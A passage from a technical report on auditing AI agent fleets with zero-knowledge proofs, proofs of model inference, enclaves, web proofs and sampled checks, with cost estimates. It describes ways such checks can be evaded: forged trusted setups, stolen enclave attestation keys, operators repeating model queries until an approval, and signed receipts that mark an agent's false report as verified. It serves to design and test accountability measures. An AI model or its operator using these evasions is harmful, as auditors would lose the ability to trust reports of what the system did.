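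Zhou; Jing and Qi; and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández all use proof systems that need a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that generates the keys for proving and verifying. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. According to American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026), the usual safeguard is a ceremony with many participants, which is secure if at least one of them destroys their secret. An operator who ran the setup alone could fake compliance, so the auditor should take part. Groth16, which Zhou uses, also needs a new setup for each new circuit, so frequent rule changes are awkward. Bulletproofs, another proof system, need no trusted setup.

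### Checking every entry

Suppose an auditor wants to know that none of the fleet's payments on a given day exceeded 5,000 euros. The auditor holds the day's root R and the number of entries. The operator runs a program that

1. reads every event record and, for each payment, the amount and its salt,
2. hashes each amount with its salt and compares the result with the hash in the record,
3. hashes the records into a Merkle tree and compares its root with R, and
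4. checks that every payment is at most 5,000 euros.

The operator then proves that the program ran correctly and found no violation. The auditor sees R, the number of entries, the cap and the answer. Step 3 prevents the operator from leaving out a large payment. The proof does not cover actions that never reached the log. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses this gap by refusing permission for an action until its record is safely stored.

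Steps 1 and 4 take little computation. The hashing takes a lot because a circuit works with additions and multiplications of large numbers, whereas SHA-256 shifts, rotates and combines individual bits. The circuit has to treat each bit as a separate number and check that it is 0 or 1.

Poseidon, the hash function in Jing and Qi's circuit, avoids this because its designers built it from the same arithmetic that circuits use. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández fit a Poseidon hash of two values and an entire policy check into their 531 constraints. Signature schemes differ in a similar way. In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a complete credential check with Poseidon and a matching signature scheme took about 300 ms on a laptop. One conventional ECDSA signature needed 163,000 constraints and about 30 seconds on a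 Raspberry Pi, a small computer roughly ten times slower than the laptop. But Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it.

An operator can avoid writing a circuit by hand by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it executed every instruction correctly. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kiesel and Heiss, 2025) uses a zkVM called RISC Zero. The programmer writes the check in Rust, and the machine returns the output with a proof and an identifier for the exact program. The auditor compares this identifier with that of the program both sides agreed on. RISC Zero's proofs need no trusted setup, and because they rely on hash functions, they should also withstand quantum computers.

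This convenience makes proofs slow. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), compiling small programs took between 0.0006 and 0.07 seconds normally, and between 57 and 979 seconds with a proof. Verification took 48 to 69 seconds, much longer than compiling the programs again. A verifier who is allowed to see the source code would therefore do better to recompile it. Similarly, if logs contain nothing confidential, a verifier would do better to check them directly.

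Conventional cryptography is a large part of the work in a zkVM too. In *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026), checking an identity certificate took 11.8 million processor cycles with an ECDSA signature and 17.4 million with an RSA signature, even with accelerators, which are special circuits that the zkVM calls for common operations such as SHA-256. Operators should also avoid running a general-purpose policy engine inside the zkVM. In *vApps* (2025), a program running in Ethereum's virtual machine inside a zkVM took up to 832 times as many cycles as ordinary Rust code.

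### Combining batches

*zkSTAR* (2025) describes proofs about sensor readings from industrial networks, meant to show regulators that the operator checked for attacks. Proving a whole day of readings at once would require far too much memory. One part of the system used about 30 gigabytes of memory, and another needed a 16-gigabyte proving key. The verifier receives a proof of only 39 kilobytes, so the operator bears nearly all of the burden.

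The operator can instead split the log into batches and combine their proofs through recursion, which means proving that other proofs are valid. This suits the structure of a Merkle tree. For the eight events of invoice 2217, one proof would show that the records under P1234 obey the cap, and a second would show the same for P5678. A third would show that both proofs are valid and that hashing P1234 with P5678 gives R. The auditor checks only the third proof. The operator can start proving each batch as soon as it closes, and later combine 183 daily proofs into one for six months.

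Kiesel and Heiss measured the computing resources this requires. Their test process calculates a product's carbon footprint, and each activity multiplies a quantity by an emission factor and adds the result to a total. They tested three ways to prove the process: all in one step, as a chain in which each proof verifies the one before it, and as separate proofs that a final step combines. They ran all the tests on an eight-core laptop.

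| Activities | One step | Chain | Separate proofs, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 s | 6.6 s | 6.7 s |
| 8 | 6.7 s | 54 s | 93 s |
| 30 | 6.9 s | 212 s | 464 s |

Without proofs, the thirty activities took 0.06 seconds in one step. The time to prove one step barely changes with the number of activities, presumably because thirty multiplications take very little time compared with the fixed time any proof needs. This doesn't show that a million entries would also take seven seconds. In the chain, each additional link adds about seven seconds, however little work it contains, so it makes sense to prove events in large batches rather than one at a time.

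Proof size is another constraint. A proof in one step takes 0.24 megabytes, but for thirty activities the chain takes 7.3 megabytes and the combined version 14.4. These proofs are larger because Kiesel and Heiss's implementation carries earlier proofs along. Their workflow software accepts at most 4 megabytes per message, a limit the combined version reached at 8 activities and the chain at 16. Kiesel and Heiss note that other ways of combining proofs would reduce the combined version to the size of the chain.

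Proving the results of database queries is a closely related problem, since the verifier must check that the answer is right without seeing the data. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) covers queries in SQL, the standard database language, and uses recursion to speed up the proofs. *VerfGraph* (2026) covers databases that store networks of connected items. On complex queries, it produced proofs 34 to 60 times faster than the best earlier system and used about a fifth of the memory. Its proofs stayed below a megabyte and took milliseconds to verify. Only the proving time rose substantially as the database grew.

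These systems suggest that an operator who expects many different questions from auditors would do better to commit to the log once, in a form suited to proofs, and answer each question against that commitment. But the auditor also needs evidence that this commitment matches the log the operator anchored. Producing that evidence requires either hashing the original log inside a proof or checking random entries in both.

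### The price of one day

None of these systems has been run on a log like the fleet's, so the price has to be an estimate. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes. A 512-byte event record needs nine blocks, each internal node of the tree needs two, and each amount needs one. For a million records and 125,000 payments, this comes to

9 × 1,000,000 + 2 × 1,000,000 + 125,000 ≈ 11.1 million blocks

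At 30,000 constraints per block, the circuit would have about 330 billion constraints. Zhou's laptop proved around 100,000 a second, so it would need 39 days to prove one day's log. To keep up, a fleet would need 39 such laptops running constantly.

With a zkVM, proving time depends on the number of cycles instead. SHA-256 in ordinary software takes about 4,000 instructions per block on the simple processor that a zkVM emulates, or 44 billion cycles for the day. A machine with a GPU that proves a million cycles a second would finish in about 12 hours. A SHA-256 accelerator would shorten this considerably.

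The operator could avoid most of this work by having the recorder build an additional Merkle tree with Poseidon, in which each leaf contains only the tool, the amount and a salt. At a generous estimate of 1,000 constraints per record, the day's records would need a billion constraints, which would take just under three hours at Zhou's speed. Splitting the day into 1,000 batches would add another two hours if combining them takes seven seconds per batch, as in Kiesel and Heiss's chain.

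The table assumes a rent of $0.40 an hour for an eight-core machine and $2 for one with a graphics processor.

| What the operator proves | Machine time | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| A range proof for each payment, without the rest of the log | 24 minutes | $0.16 |
| The whole log, with an additional Poseidon tree | 5 hours | $2 |
| The whole log, SHA-256 in a zkVM on a graphics processor | 12 hours | $25 |
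| Each invoice separately in a zkVM, without hashing | 10 days | $92 |
| The whole log, SHA-256 in a circuit | 39 days | $370 |

These prices could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, but the gap between SHA-256 and Poseidon is much larger than that. At $370 a day, the proofs would cost six times as much in one day as the fleet's event records and anchors cost in six months. Another reason to avoid the separate invoice proofs is that they would take up 30 gigabytes a day, about 60 times the size of the event records.

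The additional tree is the best option for a new system. It needs only 32 bytes per event if the recorder keeps the leaves, and the recorder can anchor both roots together. However, an operator could write 4,800 euros in one tree and 48,000 in the other for the same event. The auditor can check for this by opening random entries in both trees, although a sample would probably miss a single difference. An operator that needs certainty for every entry has to accept the extra computation of SHA-256 inside the proof or use Poseidon for the main log.

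All of this work can be done after the agents have acted. American Express likewise considers proofs better suited to batch audits than to real-time decisions. It also notes that the tools are fragmented and that agents have no widely adopted standard for exchanging proofs. A firm that builds such a system in 2026 would probably spend more on engineers than on any item in the table.

### What the questions reveal

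The statement being proved can reveal a lot, even if the proof reveals nothing else. For example, a client's limit of $10 million suggests how wealthy the client is. Gopalakrishna points out that the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which rule an agent invokes and how often, so a burst of checks against an order limit reveals that somebody is trading. And if the operator cannot prove that a payment is below the cap, the auditor can guess that it is not.

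Repeated questions are more dangerous because the answers together can reveal the hidden amount, even when every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. An auditor who may choose the cap freely can ask whether a payment is at most 2,500 euros, then at most 1,250 or 3,750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. A payment between zero and 5,000 euros in whole cents has 500,001 possible values, so 19 questions are enough to find it, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288. Totals have the same weakness. An auditor who learns the exact sum of payments up to Tuesday and again up to Wednesday can subtract one from the other to find what the firm paid on Wednesday.

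The remedy is to limit the questions an auditor can ask. Gopalakrishna's design accepts only signed rules, so an auditor cannot test arbitrary caps unless the policy team signs them. The operator and auditor can also agree on a fixed list of rules and dates before the audit, which Zhao's test for an auditable claim already requires. A single proof for a whole day hides when each payment took place. If proofs are produced during operation, the agent could attach one to every tool call, using an amount of zero where there is no payment, so that an observer could not identify payments by their proofs. This would take about three hours of processor time a day across the fleet instead of 24 minutes.

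### Rules that resist formalisation, and rules with mistakes

Zero-knowledge proofs work for rules about amounts, dates, lists and signatures, which reduce to arithmetic. Gopalakrishna gives "Is this message appropriate for the client?" as an example of a rule that does not. For such a rule, the system can record what a person or a model decided and on what evidence, but it cannot prove that the decision was right.

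Many rules combine parts that a circuit can check with parts that it cannot. For the rule "A manager must approve unusual payments after reviewing them", a circuit can check that a signature from a manager's key covers the payee and amount and predates the payment, but not whether the manager read the invoice. "Unusual" becomes provable only if the firm replaces it with something like "more than twice the supplier's average", which is a different rule and may miss the payments that worried the firm.

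When an audit requires judgement, a model can read the files. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an auditing agent in an enclave examines private files that the operator has already hashed and signed. If a file no longer matches its hash, the audit stops. Both sides keep a hash chain of the conversation. An outside party receives the model's verdict and evidence of which files it examined. This is weaker than a proof, but it can cover questions that no circuit can express.

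A proof is still valid when the rule is badly written. If the cap is 5,000 euros per payment, an agent can pay a bill of 48,000 euros in ten instalments of 4,800, and the proof will be correct because every payment is below the cap. If the log stores amounts in euros but the program compares them with a cap of 500,000 cents, a payment of 400,000 euros will pass. If the rule looks for the tool name "send_payment" and a developer adds a tool called "instant_transfer", the proof will not cover payments made with that tool.

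Mistakes in the circuit are harder to notice. If a rule limits the total paid to a supplier and the programmer forgets the range check on individual amounts, a dishonest operator can add a negative payment to bring the total back under the limit. Adapala and Alugubelly warn that an overflow in a circuit could grant unintended permissions, and that malformed circuits could hide non-compliance. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández had to correct the policy check in their prototype even though its circuit is tiny, and no independent expert has audited the circuit since.

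A reader of an ordinary log might notice such mistakes, because a payment of 400,000 euros looks wrong, but a proof hides the data that would reveal them. Someone other than the operator therefore has to review the program before anyone relies on it. Kiesel and Heiss assign this review to a certification agency, which examines the program in confidence and gives its identifier to the verifiers. The agency should also run the program on invented logs with known violations, including split payments and negative amounts.

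Checking a random sample of the entries that the program did not treat as payments can catch some of what the review misses, such as a new payment tool that the rule doesn't name.

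## Proving the model's own computation, and cheaper alternatives

A proof that every payment was under the cap doesn't show which model made the payments. For many rules this doesn't matter, because 4,800 euros is below the cap whether the approved model, another model or a clerk sent it. An auditor needs evidence about the model only when a rule allows an action from one source but not from another.

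Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved risk model. The scores alone don't reveal which model computed them, and the bank won't hand over the model. Customers of AI providers have a similar problem. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than advertised or by running the right one at lower precision. It can also overcharge for reasoning that the customer never sees. The firm with the invoice agent might claim that a validated fraud model screened every payment, or that the agent runs on the model version that passed its safety tests.

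A proof of inference shows that the model fixed by a published commitment turns a given input into a given output. Each proof covers only one output, so an action without a proof could have come from a different model. Making a proof requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A firm that rents a model over the internet doesn't have them, so it depends on the provider for proofs.

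### From a network to a circuit

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so it suits a circuit better than SHA-256 does. But its weights are fractions, and between the multiplications it applies functions such as the exponential, which a circuit cannot compute directly. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Round every weight and intermediate value to an integer, which engineers call quantisation. With a scale of 128, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 94, which stands for 0.7344.
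2. Write each layer as sums of products of these integers.
3. For each remaining function, list the permitted inputs and their outputs in a table. Wherever the network uses the function, the prover shows that the pair (x, y) appears in the table. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe these lookups as the typical solution.
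4. Commit to the circuit, the weights and the tables, so that a proof made with other weights fails.

The prover doesn't have to prove each multiplication separately. To check a claimed product C of two large matrices A and B, one can draw a random vector r and test whether

C · r = A · (B · r)

A wrong C almost always fails the test. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to multiply the matrices again. The sumcheck protocol, which many provers for language models use, applies a related shortcut to committed values. The shortcut helps less with the functions between the multiplications. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with between one and two billion parameters.

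Circuit arithmetic also wraps around at a prime p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that uses p = 2,130,706,433, because numbers below it fit into one machine word. In that arithmetic 2,130,706,440 equals 7, so a dishonest prover could swap one for the other and still pass the check. Real values come close to the limit, since a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 537 million and a softmax total can reach a billion. The prover therefore also proves that values stay within bounds that rule out wrapping.

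Ordinary inference isn't exactly repeatable either. The result depends slightly on the order in which a GPU adds fractions, and one changed token (a word or part of a word) can change every later one. A provable model therefore has to be an integer version with every rounding step fixed, and the operator has to serve that version. The conversion loses some quality. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, ranks the same next token highest as the 16-bit original does at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

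That loss is probably acceptable for processing invoices. The auditor should still insist that the safety tests cover the integer version, because it can behave differently from the original. For small models, the rounding error matters mostly near a threshold. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the error at up to one part in a thousand, which is enough to move a borderline credit score across the cut-off.

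### Small models

Scaramuzza and colleagues timed proofs on an Apple workstation with two proof systems, Groth16 and Halo2.

| Model | Parameters | Plain inference | Prove | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Groth16 | 110 | 4.7 µs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s |
| Logistic regression, Halo2 | 110 | 4.7 µs | 0.61 s | 0.16 s |
| Small neural network, Halo2 | 7,800 | 6.7 µs | 0.74 s | 0.15 s |
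| MobileNet image classifier, five sizes, Halo2 | 415,000 to 3.5 million | – | 7.7 to 7.9 s | – |

For the first three rows, proving takes roughly 90,000 to 130,000 times as long as running the model, but the absolute cost is small. If a network of 7,800 parameters screened each of the fleet's 125,000 daily payments for fraud, proving a day's results would take about 26 hours of machine time, or $10 at $0.40 an hour.

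The MobileNet times are nearly identical even though the largest model has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software, EZKL, padded all five circuits to the same power of two. The prover does the same work however many rows the model fills. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's computation layer by layer, shows the same effect. One part of a layer took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width from 64 to 768, because the circuit had a fixed number of rows and smaller models left some unused.

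Padding may not be the full explanation. The largest MobileNet performs 1.82 billion multiplications and the smallest 60 million, a 30-fold difference, so it is odd that a calibration step meant to fit the circuit to the model would choose the same size for both. Other reports on EZKL are also less favourable. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters, and in the tests for *NanoZK* the software ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine as the model grew. Scaramuzza and colleagues also ran each MobileNet only once. The 7.8 seconds are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a larger model would take.

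Work on proofs about training began earlier. ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) proved that a firm had trained a model on committed data, then let an auditor test the model and the data for copyright violations or censorship without seeing either. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, it handled MobileNet and a recommendation model. By October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* reported proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proofs took 16 to 131 seconds, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Each proof covers one challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a training run.

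### Language models

In 2024, zkLLM proved an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. Provers have since become much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of about 185 and 279 times over two other systems. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a language model's inference from end to end. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to test how numerical precision affects proving time and found that text length affects it much more. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the time about 1.8-fold.

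The largest gains came in late 2026 from provers that run on a single GPU. These include Sable and FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes for comparison.

| System | Model | Tokens | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | – | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | – | 22 s, on a CPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 s, on a CPU |
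| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion in use per token | 1,024 | 9 s each, in batches of 24 |

The rows differ in hardware and in what the proof covers, so they don't form a ranking. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices among likely tokens and where the model stopped. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

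However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The auditor knows the prompt and the reply, which for the invoice agent contain suppliers' data. Each proof also leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

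FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes. By default, though, each proof checks only the model's most likely next token for a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices among tokens, and a provider could cut a reply short and still pass verification. These criticisms come from Solberg, who built the rival system but also credits FlashProve with stronger privacy and computer-checked security proofs for its protocol.

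Agents need more than one inference per task. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified it in 0.28 seconds. The proof covers the model's inference and its exchanges with tools. It can show that the model received a certain bank balance from a tool, but the bank still has to authenticate the balance.

### The price for the fleet

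Suppose each of the fleet's tool calls follows from one inference over 4,096 tokens, slightly less than the 4,800 tokens per tool request in He and Yu's experiments. Solberg estimates that proving an inference of that length costs 6.4 cents at current GPU rental prices.

| What the operator proves | GPUs needed | Cost per day | Size of the proofs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model call | 1,070 | $64,000 | 141 TB |
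| Only calls that lead to a payment | 134 | $8,000 | 18 TB |
| One call in 1,000 | 1 | $64 | 141 GB |

Over six months, proving every call would cost $11.7 million, and the auditor would need about 220 processor cores to keep up with verification. The estimate may be low because agents' prompts tend to grow as a task proceeds, and a call with 16,384 tokens takes more than four times as long to prove as one with 4,096.

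FlashProve would be cheaper for short calls. Proving a million calls a day, at 1,024 tokens each, would occupy about 107 GPUs and cost about $5,100 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. With the default setting, however, each proof would cover only one token.

The fleet's ordinary inference would cost about $1,300 to $1,600 a day, judging by Sable's ratio of proving time to running time. Few firms would pay 40 times that amount to prove which model their agents used. Proving only the most important calls is more plausible, particularly for large payments, because a proof costs 6.4 cents and a disputed invoice may be for 48,000 euros.

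### Proving a random sample

The operator can also prove a random share a of all calls. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the average cost per call as

a × cost of a proof + (1 − a) × cost of plain inference

Suppose k calls used the wrong model. Each escapes the sample with probability 1 − a, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With Sable's price for a proof, this gives the fleet the following choices:

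| Share proved | Cost of proofs per day | 1 wrong call | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $64 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | $640 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | $6,400 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As with sampled disclosures, this works best against routine cheating. An operator who switched one call in a hundred to a cheaper model would switch 10,000 calls a day, and a $64 sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

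The operator must again commit to all the calls before the auditor draws a sample. An exact integer model makes this easier because the operator can reproduce an old call from the prompt, the weights and the random seed, so it doesn't need to store the intermediate values of every call.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested sampling on 300 inputs, three times at each rate. Logistic regression took an average of 58.79 milliseconds per input when one in 10 was proved and 5.71 milliseconds when one in 100 was, in line with the formula. Their results for one in 1,000 rest on almost no proofs, because 900 inputs at that rate produce about one proof on average. The small neural network averaged 4.8 microseconds at that rate, less than plain inference takes, so apparently no proof ran. The logistic regression averaged 1.49 milliseconds, more than twice the 0.6 that the formula gives. They describe that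 as four orders of magnitude less than the time needed to prove every input, but the fall from 594 milliseconds is only about 400-fold.

### Sampling a model that isn't exactly repeatable

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for commercial providers, which don't want to switch to integer models. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision reference model. An audit then works as follows:

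1. While answering any request, the provider records the scores the model gave to the leading candidates for each token, and sends the user a commitment to them.
2. The auditor, posing as an ordinary user, receives a reply and then reveals its identity.
3. The provider runs the reference model on the same request, forcing it to choose the same tokens.
4. It proves how far the recorded scores lie from the reference scores.

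Ordinary rounding produces smaller distances than cheating does. With Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of tokens exceeded a set distance when the provider used the advertised 16-bit precision, compared with 1.7% when it used 8-bit precision and 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion parameters.

A single audit often misses the cheating. With a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, the method flagged 42% to 99% of replies from a substituted model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies at reduced precision. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and an audit detects a bad reply with probability d, the number of audits that leaves a chance η of missing everything is

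N = log η / log(1 − αd)

With α at 10%, d at 1% and η at 5%, this gives about 3,000 audits. But Guo and colleagues protect honest providers by tolerating up to three flagged replies a day. This lowers the chance of catching the dishonest provider on a given day from 95% to about 35%, so reaching 95% would take a week of audits.

The method's main attraction is that recording the scores slows the provider by at most 1%. Guo and colleagues present IMMACULATE as independent of trusted hardware, but their prototype replaced the proof in step 4 with a computation inside a processor's enclave. That computation took 400 to 900 times as long as inference on a GPU. For a provider with billions of requests a day, 3,000 audits are negligible. For the fleet, 3,000 audits would be 0.3% of all calls, and at a 400-fold slowdown they would take more machine time than all its ordinary inference.

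The method also works only if the provider does not recognise the auditor. It assumes that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of all requests, so a provider that downgraded only one customer would probably escape detection.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a sample of the computation within a single inference instead. The server commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along one path through the network and the weights that connect them, and the auditor checks that these are consistent. For Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues report 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment and 12 milliseconds for verification, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. The proof is 3.4 megabytes and exposes the weights on the path. A server that altered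 only a small part of the computation could also escape detection, because most paths would miss that part.

### Running the model in an enclave

An enclave can attest to the model behind every call, not just a sample, at close to the normal price. Guo and colleagues cite another group's measurements, which put the overhead at about 20% for language models on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with enclave support. Grigor and colleagues estimate an overhead of roughly 0% to 30% for models and tools that run locally. At 20% to 30%, inference for the fleet would cost roughly $250 to $470 more a day, less than a hundredth of the price of proving every call. The model can run with its usual arithmetic, and the prompts and weights can stay inside the enclave.

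Older measurements can overstate or understate the overhead. Scaramuzza and colleagues list overheads of 5% to 113% for image classifiers in first-generation Intel enclaves. Those enclaves had at most 256 megabytes of protected memory, which is too little to hold a language model, and part of the overhead came from moving data in and out of that memory.

In exchange, the auditor has to trust the hardware and its maker. Grigor and colleagues warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract secret keys. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker could also use a stolen key to make an Nvidia GPU appear protected when it was not. Manufacturers generally exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. For the H100, noze's *Zero-knowledge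 proofs over inference*, a company commentary from August 2026, notes that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the declared scope.

This exclusion is serious for audits, though it may be reasonable for a bank customer worried about hackers who can't open the server. An auditor who distrusts the operator has to consider physical attacks, because the operator owns the server and can open it at any time. With a stolen attestation key, the operator could run any model and sign a statement that the approved one had run, and the auditor would see nothing wrong.

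Placing the machines in a data centre that a third party controls would help considerably. The operator could also serve an exact integer model from the enclave and prove one call in 1,000 with Sable. Forged attestations wouldn't help the operator cheat on the sampled calls. The proofs would add $64 a day, which is small compared with the cost of the enclave.

### Notarised connections to a provider

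Many agents use a model that another company hosts, and the firm can't make the provider prove anything or change its servers. Grigor and colleagues get around this with web proofs, which authenticate an ordinary encrypted connection:

1. The operator's machine and an independent notary jointly set up the connection to the provider, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The operator sends the prompt and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data and learns neither.
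3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
4. The operator shows the auditor chosen parts of it, such as the model's name and the reply, and hides the rest, such as its access key.

The auditor can then tell that the provider really sent this reply, and that the operator didn't write it. Grigor and colleagues compared web proofs with a cheaper method, in which the connection runs through a relay inside an enclave. These are their times in seconds per message:

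| Model | Direct | Enclave relay | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

These models are no longer current, but the added delay should be similar for newer ones because it depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold. By the 32nd message, four of the five models exceed that, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Summarising old messages would limit the growth. The notaries run by Grigor and colleagues also accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per connection, or about 16,000 tokens, which a long agent task can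 easily exceed.

They built a trading agent to test the system. It used the enclave relay for public market prices, which don't need to be secret, and web proofs for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 with the relay. For an agent that trades periodically or pays invoices, the extra 1.6 seconds is an acceptable delay for keeping prompts out of the relay.

A notary that colludes with the operator can sign an invented exchange. Splitting the role among several notaries, or running it in an enclave, makes this harder. The enclave version took about 12% longer over 32 messages. The auditor also has to trust the provider, because the web proof is still valid if the provider runs a different model from the one named in the request.

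A web proof also doesn't show how many times the operator queried the model. If the model doesn't approve invoice 2217, the firm can repeat the request until it gets an approval and present only the last exchange. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can select among outputs or replay old ones. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of calls, perhaps from the provider's billing records.

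### Receipts for a later audit

Some audits begin long after the model has answered. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether biased training data caused the decision, which a proof of inference can't show. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for such audits. Arc uses multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold a random-looking share of the data and compute a result together without any of them seeing the full data.

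During training, Arc produces a receipt with commitments to the training data and the model. Each prediction extends the receipt with commitments to the applicant's data and the result, and the applicant keeps the receipt. In a later audit, the data owners, the bank and the applicant enter their inputs again, and the protocol checks each one against the receipt. If the bank substitutes a fairer model, the check fails and the protocol identifies the bank as responsible. If every input matches, the parties can run the audit on the original training data, model and prediction without revealing them to one another.

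Arc's consistency checks are up to 10,000 times faster than those in earlier designs. But at least one of the computing parties must be honest, and some of the fastest protocols need an honest majority. Scaramuzza and colleagues list Arc as making no assumptions about collusion, which contradicts Arc's threat model.

Arc also doesn't remove the need for a proof of inference if the bank computes its scores alone on its own servers. Lycklama and colleagues require a separate proof in that case, because no honest party takes part in the computation. The proof becomes unnecessary only if several parties run the model together, which is slow for language models; Scaramuzza and colleagues cite 22 seconds for a single token from Llama-2-7B. Arc is a much better fit for small models that several banks train together.

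### Checking the answer instead of the model

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* makes a different case against proofs of inference. Basu argues that users of a personal assistant want to know whether an answer is true and rarely worry about which model produced it. A model can correctly compute a false answer, so a proof of inference would be valid even for a report that the bank accepted a payment the agent never sent.

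In Basu's system, the model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it. A checker compares each claim, including counts and key facts, with what the tool returned, and marks inferences as inferences. On 1,800 constructed examples in four languages, it caught 91% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It added about 12 milliseconds. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45% and took several seconds.

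Basu planted the errors in the test, and real ones may be subtler. The checker also missed 5.8% of invented tool calls, although Basu describes their detection as deterministic. The basic argument is still sound, because a user can't wait a minute and a half for a proof before getting a reply, and even an instant proof would leave most of these errors in place.

An auditor who distrusts the operator gets much less from the system, because the operator controls the signing key. If the operator wants to hide that the manager refused invoice 2217, it can sign a receipt for an approval, and the checker will mark the agent's false report as fully verified.

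If the company that runs the approval system signed the receipt instead, the user and the auditor could both use the same check. The firm would then need a proof of inference only if the rule also required a particular model.

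## Evidence from systems in use and from real AI audits

Most of the cost figures so far come from prototypes that ran for minutes or hours. Public logs of website certificates and software signatures have run for years, and ordinary people use zero-knowledge proofs in phone wallets and on cryptocurrency exchanges. There is much less evidence from AI agents in use. The best-documented audits of AI companies rely on confidential access to files and use very little cryptography.

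### Certificate Transparency

A browser uses a website's certificate to check which public key belongs to the site. A certificate authority, the company that issues certificates, can wrongly issue one that the site's owner never requested, and an impostor can use it to pose as the site. Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, puts certificates in public Merkle logs, where site owners can look for ones they didn't request. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate unless it comes with signed statements from such logs, which gives authorities a commercial reason to use them.

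Agent logs have no equivalent to that refusal. A bank accepts a payment whether or not the agent's recorder logged it, so the operator loses nothing by leaving an event out.

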